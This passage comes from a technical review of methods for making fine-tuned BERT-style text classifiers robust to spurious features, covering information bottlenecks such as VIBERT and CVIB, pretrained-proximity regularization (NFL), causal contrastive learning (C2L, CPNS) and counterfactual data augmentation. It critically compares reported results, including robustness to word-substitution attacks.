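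With 200 training examples, VIBERT beat plain BERT by 2.7 points on SNLI and 3.7 on MNLI. With 6,000 examples, the gains fell to 0.4 and 1.1 points. The test examples came from the same corpus as the training examples, so these results measure overfitting rather than reliance on shortcuts.

### Transfer to other NLI datasets

For the out-of-distribution experiment, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained on 6,000 examples from either SNLI (about 1% of the dataset) or MNLI (about 1.5%) and tested on 15 sets. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and VIBERT. The Hard sets contain the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

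| Target set | Trained on SNLI | Change | Trained on MNLI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 48.47 → 54.68 | +6.2 | 59.16 → 69.17 | +10.0 |
| ADD1 (adjectives) | 78.81 → 84.75 | +5.9 | 66.15 → 82.95 | +16.8 |
| DPR (pronouns) | 50.78 → 50.14 | −0.6 | 49.95 → 49.95 | 0.0 |
| SPR (semantic roles) | 50.21 → 65.68 | +15.5 | 59.16 → 65.61 | +6.5 |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | 50.78 → 53.44 | +2.7 | 46.28 → 49.94 | +3.7 |
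| JOCI (common sense) | 42.03 → 50.66 | +8.6 | 45.60 → 53.94 | +8.3 |
| MPE (several premises) | 58.30 → 58.10 | −0.2 | 55.10 → 50.30 | −4.8 |
| SciTail (science) | 62.32 → 74.84 | +12.5 | 72.58 → 75.68 | +3.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 65.19 → 70.67 | +5.5 | 67.88 → 70.50 | +2.6 |
| SNLI Hard | 65.72 → 68.35 | +2.6 | 56.98 → 60.29 | +3.3 |
| MNLI Hard, matched | 46.31 → 53.17 | +6.9 | 59.74 → 61.19 | +1.4 |
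| MNLI Hard, mismatched | 46.12 → 52.38 | +6.3 | 60.55 → 61.03 | +0.5 |
| SNLI | 80.54 → 81.81 | +1.3 | 64.32 → 67.87 | +3.6 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 60.51 → 64.88 | +4.4 | 72.42 → 73.06 | +0.6 |
| MNLI, matched | 61.79 → 66.76 | +5.0 | 72.73 → 74.67 | +1.9 |
| Average | | +5.51 | | +3.83 |

VIBERT gained on 13 of the 15 sets whether it was trained on SNLI or MNLI. The SNLI model lost slightly on DPR and MPE, while the MNLI model tied on DPR and lost 4.8 points on MPE. Weight decay, the regularizer that did best on average in the ordinary SNLI and MNLI tests, gained only 0.99 and 0.93 points on average.

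Some of the 15 sets come from the training corpus. Without them, VIBERT's average gain rises to 6.0 points on 13 sets for the SNLI model and 4.8 points on 11 sets for the MNLI model.

A bigger problem is that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the hyperparameters separately for each target, using labeled examples from that target's development set. For this training size, they searched over eleven values of K and two of β, or 22 combinations. Weight decay had seven possible strengths, and plain BERT had no corresponding setting. The scores come from separate test examples, but the tuning still used labeled data from distributions that were supposed to be unseen, and the averages may combine up to 15 differently tuned models. The experiment is evidence that, for most targets, some VIBERT setting transfers well. It doesn't show which setting to use without labeled target data, or how much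 a single setting would gain.

Differences in label sets also make the results harder to interpret. SNLI and MNLI have three labels, but some target datasets, such as DPR and SciTail, have two, so the researchers merged contradiction and neutral. On an unbalanced two-label dataset, a classifier can gain accuracy just by answering "entailment" more or less often. On DPR, the BERT, VIBERT and weight-decay models trained on MNLI all scored exactly 49.95%, which suggests that they gave nearly every pair the same label.

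### The hypothesis-only probe

Better transfer doesn't prove that a shortcut is gone. To check, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues froze each trained encoder, gave it hypotheses without premises, and trained a new classifier to predict the label from the encoder's output. If that output still contained the annotation artifacts, the new classifier's accuracy should be above chance, which is about 33%.

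| Development accuracy | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only BERT, encoder also trained | 61.89% | 53.46% |
| Probe on frozen BERT | 53.73% | 44.68% |
| Probe on frozen VIBERT | 36.65% | 36.43% |

The drop is large, but VIBERT's probe was trained on noisy random draws of z, while BERT's was trained on clean vectors. Noise can keep a probe from learning a cue that is still present in the mean of z, which VIBERT's own classifier uses at test time. In addition, the encoder was trained on sentence pairs, so a hypothesis alone is an unusual input for it.

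Results on the Hard sets suggest that VIBERT still uses cues in the hypothesis. If it had stopped using them, its accuracy on Hard examples should have moved much closer to its accuracy on the full test set. For the SNLI model, the gap shrank only from 14.8 points with BERT to 13.5 with VIBERT. For the MNLI model on the matched genres, it grew slightly, from 13.0 to 13.5. Some gap would remain in any case, but it should have shrunk more given that accuracy on the probe fell to near chance.

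### When a bottleneck keeps the shortcut

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argue that compression should remove shortcuts because one can solve the real task without them, so they must be redundant with the deep semantic features that the task needs. They also hypothesize that matching a few deep features takes many superficial ones. A bottleneck trained to find the most concise sufficient representation would then keep the deep features and drop the rest.

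The toy example from the first section, with its 95% shortcut and 85% genuine cue, is a useful test. Suppose the bottleneck maximizes I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) and can keep neither cue, either one, or both. Each cue is positive half the time, so keeping one adds one bit to I(Z;X). Keeping both adds about 1.69 bits rather than two, because the cues agree on 81.5% of the training data.

| Cues kept | Bits about the label | Bits about the text | Score |
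|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine cue | 0.39 | 1 | 0.39 − β |
| Shortcut | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 − β |
| Both | 0.79 | 1.69 | 0.79 − 1.69β |

Keeping only the genuine cue is never optimal, because the shortcut takes the same number of bits to encode and carries more information about the label. Adding the genuine cue to the shortcut provides 0.081 more bits about the label but requires retaining 0.691 more bits about the input, so it improves the objective only if β is below 0.081/0.691, or about 0.12. Between that value and 0.71, the bottleneck keeps only the shortcut, and above 0.71 it keeps neither.

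No value of β gives good OOD accuracy. With β below 0.12, the classifier has both cues but follows the shortcut whenever they disagree, so it scores 10% at test time. Between 0.12 and 0.71, it has only the shortcut and again scores 10%. Above 0.71, it has neither cue and scores 50%, the best result available. A real VIBERT can also pass noisy mixtures of cues, so the exact thresholds are specific to this four-way choice.

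### When the redundancy argument holds

The argument works if the shortcut adds little information about the label beyond what the genuine cue provides. If the genuine cue in the toy example were always right, the shortcut would add none, but keeping it would still take 0.29 more bits. With any β between 0 and 1, the bottleneck would then keep only the genuine cue. If both cues are imperfect and take the same number of bits, the bottleneck favors the genuine one only if it predicts the label better. But in that case, ordinary training on these two cues would also produce a classifier that follows the genuine one whenever they disagree, so the bottleneck wouldn't change any answers.

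A bottleneck could really help when there are many weak shortcuts. Suppose the genuine cue is still right 85% of the time, but the strong shortcut is replaced by three weaker ones, each right 80% of the time in training and 10% at test, with errors that are independent given the label. An ERM classifier predicts against the genuine cue when all three shortcuts oppose it, so its accuracy is 92% in training and 23% at test. If a bottleneck must either keep a cue entirely or drop it, a β between about 0.17 and 0.39 leaves only the genuine cue, and accuracy is 85% in both training and test. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues have something close to this situation in mind.

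Unfortunately, an encoder can merge cues before the bottleneck's penalty applies. One bit that records the majority vote of the three shortcuts agrees with the training label 89.6% of the time and carries 0.52 bits of information about it, more than the genuine cue's 0.39. The penalty depends on how much information z contains, however many cues were merged to produce it. VIBERT's compression layer reads the whole sentence vector, so it could merge cues this way.

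NLI may suit compression better than the toy example does, because the premise adds a lot of information. A hypothesis-only BERT reaches about 62% on SNLI, while BERT reaches 80.5% with both sentences and only 6,000 training pairs. But the spurious features have to be redundant given the features the encoder has actually learned, and a model that misclassifies a fifth of the pairs can still use a negation word to get some of them right.

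In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for linear classification. They show that a bottleneck constraint helps fix key failures when the genuine features capture all the information about the label. Their method also requires the learned relationship to hold across training environments, and their theory restricts how the test data may differ from the training data.

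Another sense of "concise" can favor the shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits needed to describe the model and to encode the training labels with its help. The model's description has a fixed length, while the labels take more bits as the number of examples grows. A simple shortcut therefore gives the shorter total on small datasets. A more complex but more predictive genuine feature gives the shorter total once there is enough data for the bits it saves on the labels to exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. If the spurious feature is the more complex one, the order reverses, and limiting the data protects the classifier from relying on it.

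They tested this on images of handwritten digits with a color and a small watermark as spurious cues. Across settings, the dataset size at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted size. These were image classifiers trained from scratch, and pretraining may make a complex feature easier to learn. Still, a rule such as "*not* means contradiction" is much shorter than a procedure for reading two sentences, so there is little reason to expect a preference for simplicity to favor meaning when the training set is small. And if a shortcut is both simpler and more predictive, as the one in the toy example could easily be, the network prefers it at any dataset size.

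### How much compression VIBERT used

In the hyperparameter search at this training size, β started at 0.0001 or 0.00001 and rose by that amount each epoch. With at most 25 epochs, it could only reach 0.0025, nearly 50 times smaller than the 0.12 at which the toy bottleneck drops its first cue. The comparison is rough because the KL term is an upper bound on I(Z;X) and may overstate how much information z contains. Even so, it's hard to be confident that selective compression produced the transfer gains.

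An ablation also supports this. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set β to zero on three small datasets, which keeps the extra layers and the smaller vector but removes any incentive to add noise. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, accuracy was 67.9% for BERT, 69.6% without the compression loss and 70.5% with it. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC, the corresponding scores were 87.8%, 88.6% and 89.2%. On both, more than half of the gain remained without the compression loss. They reported no such ablation for the OOD experiment, where it would have been most useful.

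### A bottleneck layer against word substitutions

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used almost the same design with much stronger compression. Their layer passes 100 or 200 numbers from BERT to the classifier, with β = 0.1. They tested it against programs that search for small changes to a text that flip the prediction. TextFooler, for instance, finds the words that most affect the prediction and swaps them for similar ones. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT alone and then for BERT with the bottleneck layer, when attacks may change at most 15% of the words.

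| | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2 → 93.3 | 25.3 → 37.6 | 20.7 → 32.9 |
| AG News | 94.5 → 94.2 | 9.1 → 68.6 | 13.3 → 60.7 |
| IMDB | 91.5 → 91.5 | 0.8 → 52.2 | 0.1 → 38.7 |

These are large gains with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Without the 15% limit, VIBERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 fell to 21.1%, compared with 5.6% for BERT. Adding FreeLB, which trains on small worst-case changes to the word vectors, helped further and raised IMDB accuracy under TextFooler to 64.3%. When Zhang and colleagues increased compression by raising β on SST-2, accuracy under attack rose and then fell, and at β = 10 ordinary accuracy also dropped significantly.

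Zhang and colleagues describe their target as "non-robust features," which predict the label well but are easy to manipulate. However, the bottleneck is trained to keep information that predicts the label, so it may keep these features too. A simpler explanation for the gains is that training with noise makes the classifier less sensitive to small movements of the sentence vector, such as those a synonym swap produces. The swaps appear only at test time, like the distracting sentences in the rationale experiments, so these gains are weak evidence about spurious features.

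### Staying close to the pretrained model

An information penalty is the same for two cues of equal entropy, whatever they mean. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead penalize how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state. They call their family of methods NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language."

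They first planted shortcuts by filtering the training data so that every Amazon review containing *book* was positive and every one containing *movie* was negative. In Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, every comment containing *people* was toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa in effect turned *movie* into a negative word, as the words with the closest vectors to it changed from *film* and *music* to words like *disappointing* and *flawed*.

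NFL has four versions:

- NFL-F freezes the encoder and trains only the classifier.
- NFL-PT also freezes the encoder but trains 40 additional prompt vectors.
- NFL-CO adds a penalty on the cosine distance between each token's new representation and its pretrained one.
- NFL-CP penalizes the squared change in the parameters, Σᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)², where θ₀ holds the pretrained values.

In the next table, "biased" accuracy is measured on test data where the shortcuts still hold. "Robust" accuracy is measured on texts that contain at least one shortcut word but come from data without the planted correlation.

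| | Amazon biased | Amazon robust | Jigsaw biased | Jigsaw robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| NFL-F | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| NFL-CO | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| NFL-CP | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| NFL-PT | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Trained on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

This is better evidence of robustness to a strong shortcut than VIBERT's transfer scores, because the planted words predicted the training label perfectly whenever they appeared. A pure information criterion would therefore favor keeping them. NFL penalizes reliance on them because the model has to move the representation of *movie* a long way to treat it as criticism, while *disappointing* already means roughly what the task needs. On Amazon, NFL-CP lowers biased accuracy by only 0.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 38 points.

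The method needs a penalty weight, and Chew and colleagues chose 15,000 after a search on Amazon that tracked robust accuracy. They used the same weight on Jigsaw, so the Jigsaw result is less affected by tuning. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues probably used a similar penalty as their weight-decay baseline, since the version they cite pulls parameters toward their pretrained values. Their largest penalty weight was 1. The formulas differ slightly, so the two weights aren't directly comparable, but the baseline's weak result may be due more to the low penalty weight than to the method itself.

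NFL assumes that pretraining, which uses no task labels, is unlikely to have taught the model the task's shortcuts. Chew and colleagues don't address biases from the pretraining text. The pretrained model may already associate an identity term with abuse, in which case staying close to that model would preserve the association. Freezing the encoder also didn't fully solve the problem of planted shortcuts. NFL-F still scored 12 points lower on the robust Amazon test than on the biased one, so the classifier could evidently still make some use of the shortcut words in the original vectors. For naturally occurring shortcuts such as *Spielberg*, the experiments covered detection but not removal.

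*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tries to connect this kind of penalty to the information bottleneck. It interprets a KL penalty toward a reference language model as an upper bound on the information the fine-tuned model's output carries about the prompt. That bound requires a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt, as in VIBERT, but an ordinary language model's output distribution does. If the fine-tuned model equals the reference, the penalty is zero, yet the output can still contain a lot of information about the prompt, including its spurious features.

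### Bottleneck fine-tuning since 2025

The closest successor to VIBERT, Fehr's (2025) *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (NVIB), moves the bottleneck inside the encoder, before the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. NVIB adds noise to attention's input vectors and can also reduce the weight of whole vectors, so it limits both how much information each vector carries and how many vectors contribute. James Henderson, one of VIBERT's developers, co-supervised the work.

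Fehr compared NVIB with dropout, the usual way of adding noise during training. For predicting speech quality, with models trained on English recordings and tested OOD on Chinese ones, NVIB and dropout both raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.80 to 0.83. For identifying spoken languages, NVIB scored 0.91 on one OOD test, against 0.90 for both dropout and no regularization. On a harder set of parliamentary recordings, NVIB scored 0.85, dropout 0.82 and the unregularized model 0.86. The best penalty weight for language identification was 0.0000001, so compression can have had little effect there. In *Fine-tuning Pretrained Models with NVIB for Improved Generalisation*, Fehr, Baia and colleagues report a similarly small gain in predicting missing links in a graph, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.167 for NVIB and 0.162 for dropout.

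The text experiment bears more directly on spurious features. Fehr fine-tuned a two-layer BERT with five million parameters on CivilComments, using a penalty weight of 0.1, and measured worst-group accuracy. Fehr reports better OOD performance on text too, but because the model is so small, it is unclear whether the method would help a full-sized encoder, which starts with far richer features and may need less protection from overfitting.

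## Contrastive training against spurious features: CVIB and C2L

An information bottleneck selects features using only the training labels, so it favors a strong shortcut over the genuine cue. Contrastive training can also use information about which texts should count as alike. For example, if a review of a Spielberg film and a copy that names another director count as alike, representing them differently increases the classifier's loss, even if the name predicts the label.

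### The contrastive loss

The loss starts from one text, called the anchor. It compares the anchor's representation with that of a positive, a text that counts as like the anchor, and with those of several negatives, which count as unlike it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, use a common version. For anchor i, positive p and negatives n, it is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(sᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ/τ)) ].

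Here s is the cosine similarity of two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.1, the positive has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, and there is one negative. The loss is 0.13 if the negative's similarity to the anchor is 0.6, and rises to 0.69 if it is also 0.8. Minimizing this loss therefore pulls positives toward the anchor and pushes negatives away. It is usually used together with the ordinary loss on the labels.

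The choice of pairs determines which differences the encoder learns to ignore. If texts with the same label are positives and texts with different labels are negatives, the contrastive loss favors the shortcut, just as ERM does. In the toy example from the first section, two texts with the same label share the shortcut's value 90.5% of the time but the genuine cue's value only 74.5% of the time, so the shortcut better predicts which pairs are positives.

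Suppose each text's positive is a copy with the shortcut reversed, and its negative is a copy with only the genuine cue reversed. Encoding the shortcut can then only raise the contrastive loss, however well the shortcut predicts the label. Making these copies requires knowing which cue is genuine and which is the shortcut.

### CVIB: two views of one sentence

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Variational Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, avoid this requirement by pairing each sentence with itself. Their method, CVIB, classifies the sentiment a review expresses toward a named aspect. In "The food was great but the service was slow," the label should be positive for food and negative for service.

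The CVIB paper's example of a shortcut is the phrase *never had*. It tends to come with positive labels in the training data, so a classifier can learn to predict "positive" whenever the phrase appears, whatever the aspect. The classifier then mislabels a neutral test sentence that contains the phrase.

CVIB trains two networks side by side. One is RGAT-BERT, which adds a network that reads grammatical structure to BERT. The other is a copy with a mask at each of BERT's 12 layers. The mask multiplies each of the layer's 768 dimensions by a random number z = μ + σε, with the same kind of noise ε as in VIBERT but with μ and σ learned once for all texts. With a variational bound like VMASK's, the information penalty for a layer comes to

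β Σⱼ log(1 + μⱼ²/σⱼ²).

A dimension gets a small penalty when its noise is large compared with its mean. At inference, the network uses the means without noise and zeroes any dimension whose ratio μ²/σ² has fallen to zero.

The contrastive loss uses the two networks' representations of the same sentence as a positive pair and the other sentences in the batch as negatives. After training, CVIB discards the full network and predicts with the masked one.

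This design doesn't specifically target *never had*. The mask is the same for every word of every sentence, so it can remove a dimension but not a phrase, and the label part of the loss favors any dimension that predicts the label. The contrastive part doesn't help either, because when a sentence contains *never had*, both of its views do too, and most other sentences don't. Encoding the phrase therefore makes the positive easier to tell from the negatives. The contrastive part also pushes apart sentences with the same label, since all other sentences count as negatives.

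Chang, Yang and colleagues tested CVIB on restaurant reviews from three years (REST14, REST15 and REST16), laptop reviews (LAP14) and MAMS, whose sentences mention several aspects. They also removed each component in turn, using random dropout to create the second view when they removed the mask. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Neither | Contrastive loss only | Mask only | Both (CVIB) |
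|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST14 | 84.38 | 84.82 | 85.63 | 87.59 |
| LAP14 | 78.37 | 78.97 | 79.94 | 81.35 |
| REST15 | 83.22 | 84.50 | 85.24 | 85.98 |
| REST16 | 89.71 | 89.45 | 91.56 | 92.86 |
| MAMS | 82.71 | 83.28 | 84.36 | 84.66 |
| Average | 83.68 | 84.20 | 85.35 | 86.49 |

The mask alone adds 1.7 points on average and the contrastive loss alone adds 0.5, while the two together add 2.8, somewhat more than the sum. On REST16, the contrastive loss alone slightly lowers accuracy. Chang, Yang and colleagues suggest that without the mask, the contrastive loss may lead the network to rely on spurious correlations to separate the classes.

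These test sets come from the same sources as the training data. To test robustness, the researchers used ARTS, which extends the 2014 test sets with altered sentences. Some reverse the sentiment toward the target aspect, some reverse it toward other aspects, and some add aspects with the opposite sentiment. The researchers also trained on restaurant reviews and tested on laptop reviews, and vice versa.

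| | RGAT-BERT | CVIB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (REST14) | 86.60 | 87.59 | +1.0 |
| Restaurants, ARTS | 71.64 | 77.48 | +5.8 |
| Laptops (LAP14) | 78.21 | 81.35 | +3.1 |
| Laptops, ARTS | 66.30 | 73.21 | +6.9 |
| Restaurants → laptops | 74.27 | 77.43 | +3.2 |
| Laptops → restaurants | 79.07 | 81.07 | +2.0 |

CVIB's gains on ARTS are clearly larger than its gains on the ordinary tests, which suggests that words about other aspects affect it less. The ARTS gains are still larger if the baseline for restaurants is changed from RGAT-BERT's previously published score of 86.60 to the 84.38 that the same design scored without either component in the ablation, which would make the ordinary gain 3.2 points. The gains in a new domain are about the same size as those within a domain, so they could simply reflect a better classifier.

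CVIB did worst on the ARTS sentences where the sentiment toward the target was reversed, scoring 68.3% for restaurants and 60.1% for laptops. It scored between 74% and 79% on the other two kinds of change. It therefore handles changes to irrelevant text better than changes to the genuine cue. The ablations cover only the five ordinary test sets, so it's unclear whether the mask or the contrastive loss produced the gains on ARTS.

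CVIB also did better on rare labels. On REST16, accuracy on neutral examples rose from 13% to 53%, but the test set has only 30 of them, so the gain is 12 examples. On REST15, the gain was three examples out of 34.

### C2L: letting a set of rewrites decide

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *C2L*, build their pairs from guesses about which words are causal, their term for genuine cues. C2L stands for causally contrastive learning, and it finds a causal word in each training text as follows:

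1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier and rank words by the size of the loss gradient at each word, summed over the training texts that contain it, so frequent words tend to rank higher.
2. Take the highest-ranked word in the text and partly hide it, by mixing its vector half and half with that of BERT's mask symbol. A copy of BERT that has not been fine-tuned on the task then proposes four replacements.
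3. Run the classifier on the four rewritten texts. If two get one label and two get the other, the word counts as causal. If not, try the next word.

In the training sentence "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs," the word with the highest gradient was *celebrity*, but its rewrites failed the test, and C2L selected *not* instead. C2L uses a set of rewrites for each word because the classifier makes mistakes. It might label "this movie is noisy" positive, and if that were the only rewrite, the mistake would decide whether the word counts as causal.

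C2L then makes two copies of the text x. The negative, x⁻, has the causal word masked, so its label is no longer clear. The positive, x⁺, has some other word masked. The loss is

max(0, 1 + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻)),

where d is the distance between two BERT representations. It reaches zero once the negative is farther from the original than the positive is, by a margin of at least 1. Unlike CVIB's loss, this one gives the encoder a reason to ignore particular words. It also takes more computation, about five extra hours for SST-2.

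Choi and colleagues tested C2L on counterfactual examples from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), for which crowd workers edited IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs just enough to change their labels. The classifiers were trained on about 1,700 unedited examples. Choi and colleagues also trained classifiers on one of three sentiment datasets (IMDb, SST-2 and the food reviews in FineFood) and tested them on another. The last column averages the results for all six train-test pairs.

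| | Edited IMDb | Edited SNLI | Other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.3 | 52.7 | 83.6 |
| Contrastive, pairs chosen by label | 90.4 | 52.2 | 83.8 |
| Contrastive, highest-gradient word, no check | 91.9 | 53.2 | 83.5 |
| Contrastive, one rewrite | 90.9 | 53.0 | 84.3 |
| C2L, four rewrites | 92.6 | 54.5 | 85.5 |

Choosing pairs by label made little difference in a new domain, as the toy example would suggest. On the edited reviews, most of C2L's gain came from masking the highest-gradient word, without checking that the word was causal. In a new domain, this masking alone gave no gain, and the improvement came from the set of rewrites. The largest gain, from 74.4% to 77.5%, was for training on food reviews and testing on SST-2.

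The evidence is weaker for NLI. The 1.8-point gain on edited SNLI pairs is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about two points, and accuracy on the unedited test set fell from 77.4% to 76.2%. On MNLI, the gain was 1.2 points when training on telephone conversations and testing on letters.

The rewrites protect against scattered mistakes but not against a consistent bias, because the classifier that evaluates them may itself have learned the shortcut. Reversing the shortcut always changes the prediction of the toy example's ERM classifier, and reversing the genuine cue never does. If the replacements include words that reverse the shortcut, C2L could treat the shortcut as causal and train the encoder to rely on it more. C2L is more likely to handle a name like *Spielberg* correctly, because most other names probably have little effect on the classifier, so the rest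 of the review would determine the label.

### When a text has several causal words

Replacing *excellent* in "This movie is excellent and marvelous" leaves the sentence positive, so a test that changes one word at a time may classify *excellent* as non-causal. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on Kindle book reviews in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*. A positive word had an average effect of 0.547 on the probability of a positive label when the other words in the sentence were evenly split between positive and negative, but 0.239 when the other positive words outnumbered the negative ones by three.

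Their method, CPNS, replaces the effect with two other quantities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a positive text containing the word would not be positive without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the word to a negative text would make it positive. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, given the rest of the text. If the word can only ever push the label toward positive, then

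PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ and PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

Suppose *excellent* raises the probability of a positive label from 0.50 to 0.95 in a text with no other positive words, and from 0.90 to 0.98 next to *marvelous*. Its effect falls from 0.45 to 0.08 and PN from 0.47 to 0.08, but PS only from 0.90 to 0.80. PS, rather than PN, therefore solves the problem. For a positive word, CPNS also averages PS over negative texts only, where other positive words are less common.

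CPNS adds PN and PS for each candidate word and treats the highest-ranked words as causal and the others as spurious. Treating the top 20% as causal worked best in the tests. The contrastive loss is meant to pull a text toward a copy without its spurious words and push it away from a copy without its causal words. The signs in the paper's formula are reversed, presumably because of a misprint.

CPNS raised average accuracy across six transfers between food reviews, IMDb and SST-2 from 80.7% to 83.1% for BERT, from 85.1% to 86.9% for RoBERTa and from 83.5% to 85.3% for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. It beat TarNet, the best of four baselines that estimate ordinary causal effects, by only 0.8 to 0.9 points. Correcting for shrinking effects thus accounts for less than half of the gain for BERT and about half for the other two.

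CPNS estimates both probabilities from the training data, so a strong shortcut can still appear causal. In the toy example, when the other cue is negative, PS is 0.77 for the shortcut and 0.22 for the genuine cue. The method assumes that, given the rest of the text, nothing influences both the word's presence and the label. This assumption fails for *Spielberg*, because a good Spielberg film leads reviewers both to praise it and to mention the director. Cheng and colleagues also note that negation violates their assumption that a word always pushes the label in the same direction.

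### Adding edited texts to the training data

A simpler way to use counterfactual examples is to train on them with the ordinary loss. Ravuru and Srivastava used edited texts only to test a finished classifier, but Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton added their crowd workers' edits to the training data. An edited review keeps its spurious features but has the opposite label. For example, a negative review that mentions *free* becomes a positive one that still mentions *free*, so training on both weakens the word's link to the label.

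This works very well in the toy example. Each edited copy reverses the genuine cue and the label but keeps the shortcut, so the shortcut agrees with the label in only 5% of the copies. If every text has a copy, the shortcut agrees with the label half the time overall and carries no information about it. If more than one text in eight has a copy, ERM already follows the genuine cue when it disagrees with the shortcut.

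Writing the edits by hand is slow. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated them by replacing causal words with antonyms. To find causal words, they looked for pairs of real texts with opposite labels that were nearly identical apart from one strongly predictive word in each. For IMDb, this identified 32 words, and annotators agreed that 27 of them were causal. The table gives the accuracy of a logistic regression on unedited and human-edited test reviews.

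| Training data | IMDb | IMDb, edited | Kindle | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| + antonyms, words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| + antonyms, words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| + human edits | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

When people chose the words, training on antonym edits gave accuracy within about a point of training on human edits, as measured on edited IMDb reviews. The list had fewer than 300 words, and accuracy leveled off after about 100, so choosing the words takes much less work than editing 1,707 reviews. Training on the edits also changed the classifier as intended. The weight of *free* moved from −1.41 to −0.92, still far from zero, and the weight of *awesome* rose from 0.58 to 1.84.

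The fully automatic edits lowered accuracy on unedited IMDb reviews by 7.4 points. Wang and Culotta attribute such losses to shortcuts that still work in the original test data. But human edits weaken those shortcuts too, and they didn't lower accuracy, so a bigger cause is probably the quality of the antonym edits, which sometimes replace *fantastic* with *inferior*, for example. With an LSTM, the automatic edits raised accuracy on edited IMDb reviews by 3.7 points but lowered it on unedited ones by 12.

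### What the edits leave out

High accuracy on edited reviews doesn't guarantee high accuracy on other OOD tests, because the training and test edits are of the same kind. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples helps on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. It also finds that the edits can make a model less robust on challenge examples.

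Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the features editors change are genuine, but training on the edits can keep the model from learning other genuine features that the editors did not change. Qiu and colleagues summarize and extend this explanation.

The reason is easy to see in a linear classifier. Let r be the value of the feature that the editor changes, r′ its value after the edit, and c the value of everything else. The classifier scores the original text w₁r + w₂c and the edited copy w₁r′ + w₂c. The two texts need different labels, but their scores differ by only w₁(r − r′), so only w₁ can separate them. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the edited feature a large weight and does little to train the weights on the rest.

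In effect, this treats every unedited feature as spurious. If the toy example had a second genuine cue that was also right 85% of the time, and the editors left it unchanged, it would be right only half the time in the combined data, and a classifier trained with ERM would ignore it along with the shortcut. In sentiment analysis, if the edits mostly swap *good* for *terrible*, the classifier may rely on such adjectives and misclassify "This movie is not that good."

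Qiu and colleagues compared training on human edits with training on the same number of unedited texts. The next table gives average accuracy on four OOD sentiment datasets and five OOD NLI tests.

| | BERT, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 85.42 | 52.41 | 87.14 | 64.65 |
| No edits, contrastive loss | 85.75 | 52.44 | 89.27 | 65.93 |
| Human edits | 86.34 | 52.69 | 87.65 | 63.82 |
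| Human edits, PairCFR | 87.66 | 55.59 | 89.87 | 66.78 |

With the ordinary loss, human edits raised accuracy by less than a point in three cases and lowered it by 0.8 points in the fourth. They did the most harm on a stress test of negation, where BERT's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.4% and RoBERTa's from 52.5% to 45.8%.

Qiu and colleagues' method, PairCFR, puts each text and its edited copy in the same batch and adds the contrastive loss. The negatives include both the edited copy and unrelated texts with other labels. The unrelated texts differ from the anchor in many ways, so the encoder can use unedited features to push them away. Too many of them weaken the edited copy's effect, and accuracy levels off or falls slightly in large batches.

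PairCFR did better than ordinary training on the edits in all four columns. For RoBERTa on sentiment, however, most of the improvement didn't require edits. Training with a contrastive loss on unedited reviews and their back-translations (texts translated into another language and back) reached 89.27%, 0.6 points below PairCFR. The edits helped BERT more, especially on NLI.

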